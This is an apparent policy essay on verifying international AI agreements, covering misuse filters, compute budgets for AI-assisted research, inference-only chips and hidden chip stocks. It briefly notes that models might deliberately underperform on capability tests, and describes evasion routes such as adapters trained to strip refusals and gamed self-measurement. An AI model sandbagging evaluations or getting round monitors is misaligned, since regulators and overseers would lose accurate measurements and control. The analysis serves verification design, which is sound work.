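Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. At that pace, they would match Astra in about January 2027, though a lag in general ability may not hold for cyber skills. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, published in July, said that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights, probably lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but that Chinese developers would likely have a model with such abilities within six months. That is also around January 2027, but for a lower bar than matching Astra.

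If those estimates are right and developers keep publishing weights, Astra's restrictions still give defenders a useful few months to repair vulnerable software before attackers can get something comparable. An agreement meant to last longer would have to require tests before publication and ban the release of weights above some level of danger. A verifier could easily detect most violations because they would be public, but nobody could recall the copies. Governments would also have to persuade countries outside the agreement to follow the same rule.

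Transformer predicts that China will accept limits because open models with advanced cyber skills would threaten Chinese computers as much as anyone else's. It cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering restrictions on advanced models, which could mean fewer open-weight releases.

Phones and laptops have no taps or inspectors either, though their limited memory offers some protection. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 32 billion one-byte weights, about a thirtieth of a trillion-weight model. But small models improve as algorithms do, and hardware checks designed for large sites don't cover personal devices. For these, the agreement would again depend on what developers were allowed to publish.

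### Users' privacy

A check on misuse has to examine what people ask the model. Under tap-based designs such as Cankaya's and the one in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, conversations stay with the company, but the company must store them for as long as the verifier may want to check them. A service therefore couldn't keep a promise to delete its users' conversations.

Plan A's fully private services keep no record of requests, so nobody could re-run them later. The cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents on these services is large compared with what misuse requires. At 10% utilisation, that many chips could generate more than 4 billion 1,000-token answers a day using a model with 100 billion weights. A private service could still run filters, as long as the hardware proved at the time of each request that they were on, but both sides would have to trust that hardware.

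Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. For further work, *Plan A* suggests speeding up the development of AI auditing that preserves privacy. An AI auditor might read the records inside the isolated facility and report only violations, so humans would not need to read users' records. But both governments would have to agree on a list of what the auditor should report, and a government could later add political dissent to it.

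### Military and intelligence users

Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that. They rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them:

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
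| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing is politically limited because the sending state must be willing to accept the risk that the recipient will misuse what it gets. Weapons rate poorly because many are mobile and governments are unwilling to let rivals examine them.

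Harack and colleagues expect data-centre computing to become verifiable. That would include both OpenAI's public service and a military hacking unit's use of Astra on a server. The researchers' designs aim to protect state secrets, so in principle the unit could prove its compliance without revealing its targets. But it is hard to imagine an intelligence agency putting records of its operations into a facility that a rival had helped to build. Governments would more likely ask for an exemption.

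A limit on the number of exempt chips wouldn't achieve much. Eight H100s running a model with 100 billion weights at 10% utilisation could produce about 350,000 answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long. The verifier could count the chips and perhaps confirm that the weights stayed on the site, but it couldn't tell whether the agency was defending a power grid or attacking one, or whether it was passing answers to a criminal group. An agreement with this exemption would offer some protection against criminals and terrorists who used the other country's models, but very little against the other government's own hackers.

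Governments have a weaker case for exemptions on biological and chemical weapons than on cyber operations. Most have renounced these weapons by treaty, while many openly maintain military cyber units. The parties could therefore require the weapons filters for government users too, with exceptions only for declared defensive laboratories. Inspectors of those laboratories would again struggle to tell defensive biology from offensive.

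## Verifying that AI is not used to speed up AI research

A treaty might restrict AI R&D assistance, meaning the use of AI systems to do or speed up research that makes AI more capable. A cap on the size of training runs does little to prevent this. Because requests for such assistance look like those of other programmers, the people making them are harder to identify than defensive biologists, who are a small group working in known laboratories.

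### Why a cap on training runs is not enough

In much AI research, someone thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, compares the two, and tries again. AI systems can now help with every step. When an AI does the thinking and coding, that is inference, which a training cap doesn't cover, and the experiments can be small.

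The MIRI draft requires no approval for training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would finish a run of that size in 42 minutes. They could complete about 35 a day, or more than 12,000 a year, without needing approval for any of them. This is one reason the draft also bans some research.

The AIs that do the research may need few chips to run. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), about 30,000 AI agents (programs that work through long tasks by calling a model many times) were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second using a model with 100 billion weights, all 30,000 would need about 3,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. The real number could be many times higher, depending on the size of Claude and how much the agents read.

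A cap on training might still slow research a little, because some improvements only show their value in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A team limited to small runs might discard it. Davidson thinks this effect would do little to prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. But his estimate depends on a guess about how companies measure progress today, when they can do a large run whenever they like. Under a cap they couldn't, so the effect would probably be larger.

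AI researchers might also find a completely new design that needs little compute. A participant in the discussion *introduction for and reactions to plan a* replies that such discoveries have been rare, but would worry more if given an argument that the inputs to discovery would be much higher under Plan A. Tens of thousands of research agents might raise those inputs that much.

### How much research AI already does

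On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research on a scale that Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

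Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, announcing in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

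Both companies measured themselves. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records, and has acknowledged that its own models did the rating. Such a score would be easy to manipulate, because the same job counts as AL4 work if an engineer gives Claude a broad goal but as AL3 work if the engineer splits it into closely directed steps. A company that wanted to stay below a treaty limit could tell its staff to write narrower prompts.

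Staff surveys may be no better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's February risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review cites earlier research in which people gave poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also criticises the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A treaty that applied only at AL5 might therefore take effect too late.

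The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research gets overall. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Amdahl's law would predict this, because when one part of a process gets faster, the slower parts limit the overall speed. If the 26% of work led by Claude used to take 26% of everyone's time and now takes none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of another 64% of the work, research would be about 2.4 times as fast, or less if people had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

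The Institute for Progress has collected evidence for and against the view that AI is speeding up AI research. In one experiment by Anthropic on an open problem in AI safety, its models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar time budget managed 23%. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that capabilities began to improve faster with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The institute thinks that even full automation might only maintain the present rate of progress, for instance if models ran short of useful data.

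Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how models went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in a test called CORE-Bench to saturating it fifteen months later, but acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes this evidence as almost entirely "patchy, voluntary releases" and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

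### Four possible rules

The most direct rule would require models to refuse requests for help with AI research. A verifier could check this much as it would check a misuse filter. But a researcher can ask for a faster matrix multiplication or a cleaner data set without saying what it's for. A filter strict enough to block such requests would also block lawful work on fraud detection or medical imaging. The rule would also have to cover the copies that AI companies run for their own staff, who do much of the research that matters.

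Governments could instead cap the compute that each company uses for experiments and internal inference. The verifier would need to see how much computing each site did and how much of it served real customers, but wouldn't need to read the research. A company could try to evade the cap by selling its service to a shell company that did research on its behalf, so the verifier would also have to check who the large customers were.

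A stricter rule would allow only approved research projects. The company would submit a plan, and the verifier would check that the code and the recorded workloads matched it. Cankaya expects the records from network taps to uniquely identify each forward pass (a single run of a model over its input). That would let a verifier match a job to its entry in the project's log and re-run it to confirm what the chips computed. These checks would not prove why the company wanted the result. For example, a team approved to train a speech recogniser could use the project to test a training method that also works for chatbots.

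Finally, governments could require companies to publish their research, as under Plan A, and let competitors and academics look for violations. The verifier would then have to make sure the logs are complete, but would need much less skill to interpret them.

### Plan A's rules for AI research

Plan A allows companies to use AI for AI research. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a deal to ban "runaway intelligence explosions". The AI Futures Project expects that companies would otherwise have fully automated AI R&D in 2030, a year after the deal. After the six-month halt, companies may train models and run experiments only in R&D data centres, where they log their work and publish almost all of their research. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that operators must also enter basic information, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database, and that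 it must be possible to prove they are running the code they claim to run. Regulators can ban particular methods, and the two governments raise the limit on capabilities together until they pause it at the level of the best human experts.

Under these rules, AI may do nearly all of the research as long as the resulting models stay below the limit. Regulators therefore need to measure how capable each new model is, rather than decide whether each request counts as AI research. They could underestimate a model that deliberately performs badly in tests.

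*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by one of the plan's authors, argues that a slowdown should aim to increase safety effort and the "payable safety tax" (roughly, the extra burden companies can bear to do things safely) more than to cause delay as such. It also argues that transparency makes nuanced rules easier to write, because regulators who can see how a company uses its research agents can restrict one dangerous use and leave the others alone. Rodriguez and Cox expect progress to continue during the slowdown, with "economic growth roughly doubling every year."

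The rules are looser for ordinary customers. People who use an inference data centre may send it any request, including one to design a better training algorithm. They could lawfully test the resulting algorithm only in an R&D data centre, but a covert project could test it on hidden chips, as it could any published algorithm.

### What happens when a filter reads every request

Suppose a treaty banned requests for AI research, and users of all the declared sites together sent a billion requests a day. If 0.1% of these, or one million, were forbidden, a filter that caught 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the lawful ones would produce 950,000 correct flags and about 10 million false alarms a day. It would miss 50,000 forbidden requests.

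Only about one flag in eleven or twelve is correct. If each flag took a reviewer one minute, the verifier would need about 23,000 people working eight hours a day, and they would spend most of that time reading the work of people who had not violated the limits. To make half the flags correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1% without missing more violations.

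A second filter could check everything that the first one flags. How much this helps depends on whether the two filters make the same mistakes:

| Method | Correct flags per day | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 950,000 | 9.99 million | 9% |
| Two filters with independent errors | 902,500 | 99,900 | 90% |
| Two filters, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 902,500 | 5 million | 15% |

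The last row is probably closer to what would happen. A hospital statistician's work training a small neural network does look like AI research, so if one filter misclassifies the request, another often will too.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives some idea of what automated review can do at this scale. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human.

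Fifty cases a week is manageable, but Anthropic's monitors look for dangerous behaviour by agents, which is easier to define than AI research. Anthropic trusts the software that discards the other 99,950 transcripts, whereas a rival government would want to inspect it. That government would also want to know how many violations the software missed, which it couldn't work out from the number of escalations.

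### Watching accounts, projects or compute

A verifier gets stronger evidence by adding up the flags for each account. Suppose two accounts each send 1,000 requests a day. The owner of one does only lawful work, and the filter wrongly flags about ten requests. The owner of the other uses a fifth of the requests for forbidden research, and the filter flags about 198. The verifier can tell these accounts apart even with a poor filter, unless the lawful customer's work resembles AI research. A bank's data science team might trigger hundreds of false alarms a day, but an investigator would have to clear the bank only once rather than clear every request.

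Researchers could avoid this by spreading their work over many accounts, but that would be difficult for a large project. Anthropic's billion decisions in August come to about 32 million a day. If each decision were one request, and no account sent more than ten requests a day, a project of that size would need over three million accounts. A project one-hundredth as large would need about 32,000, which a government could probably create if the company didn't check identities carefully.

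The filter also works much better where research is common. In an AI company's research department, half of all requests might be forbidden under such a treaty. Out of a million requests, the same filter would correctly flag 475,000 and raise 5,000 false alarms, so 99% of its flags would be right. But the verifier would already know that an AI company does AI research. It would need to determine which of that research the treaty allowed, and individual requests may not contain enough information to tell.

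Someone who reviews whole projects can see more than someone who reviews individual requests. They can read the plan, ask the researchers what they are trying to find out, and notice that a supposed medical model has been tested mainly on programming puzzles. There are also far fewer projects than requests. If a company had 500 projects, 50 reviewers could follow ten each.

This would require a lot of access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its own employees get. Evaluators with that much access could judge a project's purpose, though an American company would be much less willing to give it to Chinese officials. *Plan A* also lists lie detectors among its suggestions for further work. They might help inspectors find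 out what a project was for, though *Plan A* acknowledges that they have downsides.

A compute budget lets the verifier avoid most questions about what the computation is for. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and may use 5% of them, or 50,000, for research and internal inference. The verifier has to confirm that the other 950,000 are serving customers. If the accounts are accurate to within 1% of the whole fleet, the company could divert at most 10,000 more chips without being noticed, which would put it 20% over the budget. That would be a violation, but it might not speed up progress very much.

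The budget would also have to shrink as research became more efficient. If experiments and research agents became three times as efficient each year, the rate the MIRI draft assumes for training, then after two years 50,000 chips could do as much research as 450,000 could at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to reduce it to about 5,600 chips by then. They might well disagree about the number, since nobody can reliably measure how much research a chip can do.

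Even so, a budget seems the best main rule, because a verifier can check it with equipment it would need anyway. Project reviews could then focus on the few companies with large research budgets, while account monitoring could be used to detect big research efforts that rely on public services. Reading individual requests would make more sense for following up suspicions than for finding violations.

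### The Institute for Progress proposal

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded that "pacing" was too vague and proposed a two-part definition. Governments would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for those activities. A company that exceeded a threshold would then have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as making further automation safer, protecting society from the consequences, or getting existing AI to more users.

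This rule is much looser than Plan A's limit on capabilities. It would restrict nothing below the thresholds, and the institute says that even paced research might improve AI much faster than today's research does. The institute isn't sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, therefore recommends preparations that would be cheap or useful even if research automation turned out to be harmless. These include a consortium to develop verification technology and a fully verifiable data centre. The institute also wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth.

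To apply the proposal in a treaty, a verifier would have to establish whether a company had crossed a threshold. The institute doesn't give numbers, and leaves open whether thresholds should depend on the speed of research or on the kind of capability it aims at. If the parties chose a threshold of 50% of research at AL4, the obvious evidence would be the company's own index, which has all the weaknesses of self-measurement. The parties would also have to measure often. Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so an annual check might come long after a company had crossed the threshold.

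Fist and colleagues recommend that companies voluntarily publish information about their progress in automating research, and would reserve legal mandates for information about risk management. Two bills in Congress would produce some relevant evidence. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report confidentially on catastrophic risks from the internal use of frontier models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports about some internal models, including any model that had shown without prompting that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A treaty that relied on thresholds would need stronger reporting requirements than these, because a foreign government couldn't act on reports that only American officials had read.

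The verifier would then have to confirm that the company had moved its resources. Chips reassigned from research to serving customers show up in the compute accounts. Staff are harder to track, because an engineer who transfers to a product team can keep working on the old problem. If the company says it moved its chips to safety research, somebody has to decide whether that is true.

### Whether safety research can be told from capability research

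There are good reasons to think that safety research can often be told apart from other AI R&D. Anthropic already separates the two in its own accounting. According to Mint, in the week from 13 to 20 July safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI R&D, and about 12% of its computing power for AI-driven R&D. Some projects are easy to classify. If a team looks for ways past a misuse filter, or builds a monitor that stops agents from breaking into other computers, its results will be of little use to someone who wants to train a stronger model.

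Other projects serve both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Researchers who find out how a model represents facts may learn how to train one that stores more of them. Safety and capabilities research also use some of the same tools, so an agent that can do one can probably do much of the other. Anthropic's models outperformed the two human researchers on a safety problem by proposing and testing hypotheses, which is also how people find better training algorithms.

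A company would also have a strong incentive to label capability research as safety research. Suppose it uses 100,000 chips for research, of which 6,000 do safety work. A treaty then halves the 94,000 chips that do capability research, but places no limit on safety. The company reports that it has moved the other 47,000 chips to safety, which now has 53,000. If a fifth of that work is really capability research, the company is using 10,600 more chips for capabilities than the treaty allows, an excess of 23%. Anthropic's 14-day limit depends on the same distinction, and the company itself decides how to classify each project.

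Each answer is right about some projects, so an unlimited exemption for safety would be a mistake. The parties could agree on a list of projects that clearly count as safety research and give each company a separate allowance for them. With a research budget of 50,000 chips and a safety allowance of 5,000, a company that mislabelled everything in the allowance would gain only 10% more chips for its other research. Projects that advance both safety and capabilities would count against the main budget. Companies would then have less reason to do them, including some of the alignment work that a slowdown is supposed to make time for.

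## Chips that can run models but not train them

A treaty could avoid much of this inspection if the chips themselves could not train frontier models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. Under the proposal, factories would stop making AI chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones.

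Holliday suggests a pause of perhaps ten years by both the United States and China. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, he, Fithian and the economist Barry Eichengreen write that it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. People would keep the economic benefits of existing models, and researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared projects in internationally controlled "scientific preserves".

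### What training needs that inference doesn't

When a model answers a question, data passes forward through its layers and the weights stay the same. Training starts with the same forward pass, but the chip then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. Training also takes more memory. Common methods store about 16 bytes for each weight, while inference can use one byte or less. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 16 terabytes to train and one terabyte or less to run. Training also needs the fast links that a bandwidth limit would restrict because, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, each training step has to wait until every GPU has shared its results.

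A designer could make a chip bad at training by giving it little arithmetic capacity, little memory or slow links to other chips. Cutting arithmetic capacity looks attractive because inference often leaves it idle. A model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time (decoding) and spends most of that time reading weights from memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a GPU uses less than 10% of its arithmetic capacity during decoding. A designer could therefore remove most of that capacity from a decoding-only chip with little loss of speed.

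Chipmakers are already splitting prefill and decoding between different chips for commercial reasons. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how Nvidia bought the inference business of the chip designer Groq for $20 billion in December 2025, then combined its own GPUs for prefill with Groq's chips for decoding. AMD announced a similar partnership with Cerebras in July 2026.

Prefill is harder to separate from training. Amazon designed its Trainium chip for training, but Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium* reports that it excels at prefill. Chips with little arithmetic capacity would process long documents or large programs slowly. If governments wanted fast prefill, they would have to allow chips with strong arithmetic and rely on another obstacle to training, such as slow links between chips.

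Making a chip slow at training may also not be enough to prevent large training runs. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If an inference chip trained at a twentieth of the speed, two million of them could in principle do the same work, and the world might well make more than that in ten years. A safer design would prevent anyone from changing the model's weights at all.

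### Building the model into the chip

The op-ed gives the example of an inference-only chip with an approved model's design and weights built permanently into its circuits. Taalas, a Canadian company that AMD agreed to buy in August, already makes a chip of this kind. The company's HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, while drawing about 200 watts. Nobody has published independent tests, and a GPU narrows the gap by serving many users at once.

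Frontier models are much larger. At the HC1's density, a model with a trillion weights would fill 125 chips, each holding a different part of the model. A newer manufacturing process would reduce that number, but nobody has yet shown that the approach works for a model that large. China may be able to develop such chips too. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), co-written by staff of the Chinese chip company Cambricon, proposes another design that builds a language model's weights into the hardware.

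The commercial disadvantage is that the chip becomes obsolete along with its model. Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* expect the chips to suit only large, predictable workloads, and think most companies will prefer GPUs that can also run newer models. Taalas says it can switch to a new model by changing two metal layers of the chip, but this doesn't help customers who already own the chips. As the op-ed points out, a pause would remove much of this disadvantage because companies would no longer replace their frontier models every few months.

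The HC1 isn't completely fixed, because it has some ordinary memory for the current conversation and for low-rank adapters, which are small trainable add-ons. Someone could train an adapter on a few hidden GPUs to remove the model's refusals, then load it onto thousands of lawful chips. A treaty would have to ban adapter support or restrict it to approved adapters.

### Locking a chip to approved models

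Holliday also suggests that designers could restrict inference-only chips to models that have passed safety standards. If the weights are part of the circuits, the restriction is automatic. A chip that loads its weights from memory would need to check them first. The two governments might each sign the hash of an approved model, and the chip would not load any weights whose hash lacked both signatures. The governments could then add or withdraw a model by changing the list of approved hashes, without replacing the chips.

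The lock is easier to update than permanent weights but also easier to defeat. An owner with months of access to the chip could look for a flaw in the lock, and one flaw might unlock every chip of the same design. The manufacturer could also build in a secret bypass. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists enforcement built into hardware among the technologies that do not yet meet the standard a treaty would need. A chip with permanent weights is much harder to cheat with. A bypass for a lock might take a few transistors among billions, but the circuits and memory for large-scale training would take up a lot of space, and inspectors could look for them by cutting open a random sample of chips.

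### Replacing the chips that already exist

Switching to the new chips would take years because they take time to design and produce. In the meantime, people would run their models on the old ones. Fithian proposes that governments register the old chips and verify either that nobody is training with them or that their owners have set them up in a way that makes training hard. Once the new chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the old ones.

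He thinks governments could find the vast majority of existing chips through sales and tax records, since a business that hid a $10 million purchase from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction. The op-ed concedes that countries might not keep up the pause without a sufficiently complete census. Older chips that the census missed could go on training models in secret.

For most of this period, the hardwired pause would need the same monitoring as other plans. Suppose the world has ten million training-capable chips and retires one million a year. After nine years, a million would be left, ten times as many as Fithian thinks OpenAI used for Astra. Governments could shorten the period by paying owners to scrap their chips early, but the new chips would have to be ready to replace them.

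Fithian acknowledges that the tools for monitoring these chips are still in development. He argues that they needn't be very precise, because a violator would have to occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get significantly beyond Astra, while pretending to use them for something else.

The preserves would need monitoring for as long as they existed. In 100 days, a preserve with 10,000 H100s could do 35 times as much computing as the MIRI draft allows for a single training run. Inspectors would have to check its workloads as closely as Plan A's auditors check an R&D data centre.

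### Why the length of the pause depends on algorithms

Fithian's argument becomes weaker as algorithms improve. The table shows how many of today's chips a cheat would need to match a training run on 100,000 chips in the same amount of time:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 62,000 | 39,000 |
| 1.5 times | 13,000 | 1,700 |
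| 2 times | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3 times | 410 | 2 |

If algorithmic progress continues at the threefold rate the MIRI draft assumes, two chips could reproduce Astra by the end of a ten-year pause. A model that needed ten times as much computing would take 17 chips. No census could find every group of 17 chips, so a pause that long is realistic only if algorithmic progress slows a great deal.

The pause would itself slow that progress, because researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments, though nobody knows by how much. Researchers could still work out new ideas on paper, or ask an approved model for them, and test the ones that need the least compute on whatever chips they had. The hardwired pause might therefore need something like MIRI's research ban, which would be difficult to enforce.

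### What the chips would do about misuse

If a chip can run only approved models, nobody can use it to run a stolen model or one with its refusals trained away. This would be an improvement over GPUs, which run any weights their owner loads. Barnett argues that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments must either detect prohibited uses or verify that chips run only safe models, and must cover even small clusters. Inference-only chips would make that verification much easier.

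But governments would first have to choose which models to approve, and the most useful ones, such as Astra, may be dangerous. If governments approved only weaker models, customers would lose much of what they have now. If they approved Astra, criminals could use it too unless a filter blocked harmful requests. The lock would therefore have to cover the filters as well as the weights, or inspectors would have to keep sampling requests.

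If a model's weights were built permanently into a chip, its developer also couldn't correct flaws in the model after the chip was made. When someone finds a way past a model's refusals today, the developer can retrain the model within days. The owner of a chip with built-in weights could only add a better filter outside the model or buy a new chip.

### AI research on inference-only chips

Holliday says the chips would block recursive self-improvement through training, whether a human or an AI tool attempted it. They would not stop an approved model from working on AI research. Tens of thousands of agents could spend the pause designing algorithms, writing code and preparing training data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that if a model is capable of restricted research, someone has to apply classifiers to all of its prompts, tool use and outputs. Because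 inference takes relatively few chips, nearly every relevant cluster would need this monitoring. The paper also warns that better training data could make AI more dangerous and would be hard to detect.

The agents would at least have trouble testing their ideas. Ten hidden H100s would take about a month to complete one experiment of 10^22 FLOP. But a company could store its most promising ideas and data until the pause ended, then make several years' progress in a short time. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, one option for a temporary pause is to require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. This would stop companies from running their own research agents, although a company could still hire a customer to ask the models its research questions.

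A frozen model can also become more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how developers can get frontier-level results from a smaller model by sampling many answers, connecting it to other software, or letting it reason for longer. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, and a computer can recognise a correct solution, 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one. Ten years of better inference chips could make inference very cheap, which would let people afford many more attempts.

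Reinforcement learning is a more direct way around the pause, because much of it consists of generating attempts at tasks, which is inference. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. If GPUs run at 5% of their peak speed when generating and 40% when learning, generation takes up about 73% of the total chip time. If the developer trains the model on only one attempt in ten, generation takes up 96%. A training run that needs 10,000 GPUs could then use about 360, with many inference chips doing the generation.

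This works only if the inference chips can load the new weights after each update. A chip with permanent weights can't, and a lock would reject the new weights as unapproved. A developer could still collect one round of attempts from the approved model and use them to train another model elsewhere, but would lose the repeated cycle that makes reinforcement learning so effective. Adapters would be a loophole here too, since a developer could update the adapter after each round and leave the main weights unchanged. The restriction to approved models, which Holliday mentions as an optional addition, therefore seems essential to the proposal.

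### Comparison with monitoring ordinary chips

| | Monitored GPUs | Inference chips with a lock | Chips with built-in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle to training | Inspectors and their equipment | Weak training hardware and the lock | Nobody can change the weights |
| How to introduce a new model | Load a file | Load a file that both governments have signed | Make new chips |
| How to stop help with AI research | Monitor requests | Monitor requests | Monitor requests |
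| When it could start | Once the monitoring equipment is ready | After new designs and years of replacement | After new designs and years of replacement |

Inference-only chips would move much of the inspection from thousands of data centres to a few factories. This is practical because the supply chain is so concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. One German company, Zeiss, supplies the mirrors. Fithian says China has come closest to building a whole supply chain of its own but still depends on foreign components.

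The factory inspections would have to be strict, because the same machines can print either kind of chip. A standard wafer, the silicon disc on which factories make chips, has room for about 60 of the largest AI chips. A cheater would need only about 1,700 wafers to make 100,000 GPUs, which is less than a week's output for a large factory. Inspectors would have to check the chip designs as well as count the wafers. They could also track the fast memory that GPUs need, which few companies make.

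Halting production has a further advantage in a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if the world's compute keeps growing while everyone obeys the rules, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, even though it starts just as far behind. If a project could always divert 1% of the world's GPUs and the total doubled every year, the project could divert 32 times as many after five years. Under the hardwired pause, the number of GPUs would shrink, so the project would have to work with fewer or older chips.

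The op-ed anticipates the objection that its plan would slow AI down, and replies that slowing AI is the aim. It also addresses the temptation to cheat, arguing that the parties are in a repeated game, so a state that cheats may lose more when the agreement collapses than it gained. It warns that the developers of the approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. Permanent weights would make this worse, because a customer who wanted to change supplier would have to replace the hardware.

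If the agreement collapsed after a hardwired pause, both sides would have large numbers of chips that couldn't train anything. Before they could resume the race, they would have to switch their factories back to GPUs and wait for enough chips, which would probably take many months. They could use that time to try to negotiate a new deal, unless one of them had kept a large stock of old GPUs. Plan A, by contrast, could leave them with ten or even a hundred times the compute for a renewed race.

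## Finding undeclared chips and secret projects

Taps, sensors and locks only help with chips that inspectors know about. A government that wanted to break an agreement might therefore keep some chips off the register and use them for a covert project. Plan A tries to estimate how large such a project could be.

### How many chips could stay hidden

The verifier's basic method for finding undeclared chips is to take the number that factories have made, subtract those that owners have scrapped and those at declared sites, and trace the rest through sales records.

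The records have to be very accurate. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. A 1% error in the figures for production or scrapping would amount to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the project expects a covert effort to have.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says the governments would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The project's supplement on covert projects gives a range, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Plan A*, a list of further research by Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario. If both sides were competent and China began diverting chips a year before the deal, China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, so there might be a one in ten chance of more than 1.4%. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

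These figures are reasonably consistent. The 1.5 million is 0.75% of 200 million, near the middle of the range. The 1.5% that Alexander leaves unlocated is just above the top of that range, so his figure is close to the worst case.

But the percentages are shares of the world's chips, so they don't support Alexander's claim that the United States could be confident of at least 98.5% of China's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it had the same share in 2029, hiding 1.4% of the world's compute would mean hiding 14% of its own, and the United States could account for only 86% of China's chips.

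The team adds in a reply that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection". The estimate therefore seems to cover what a government could set aside at the start rather than what it could keep secret for ten years. Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain. In one branch of the scenario, the project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

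### What the hidden chips could do

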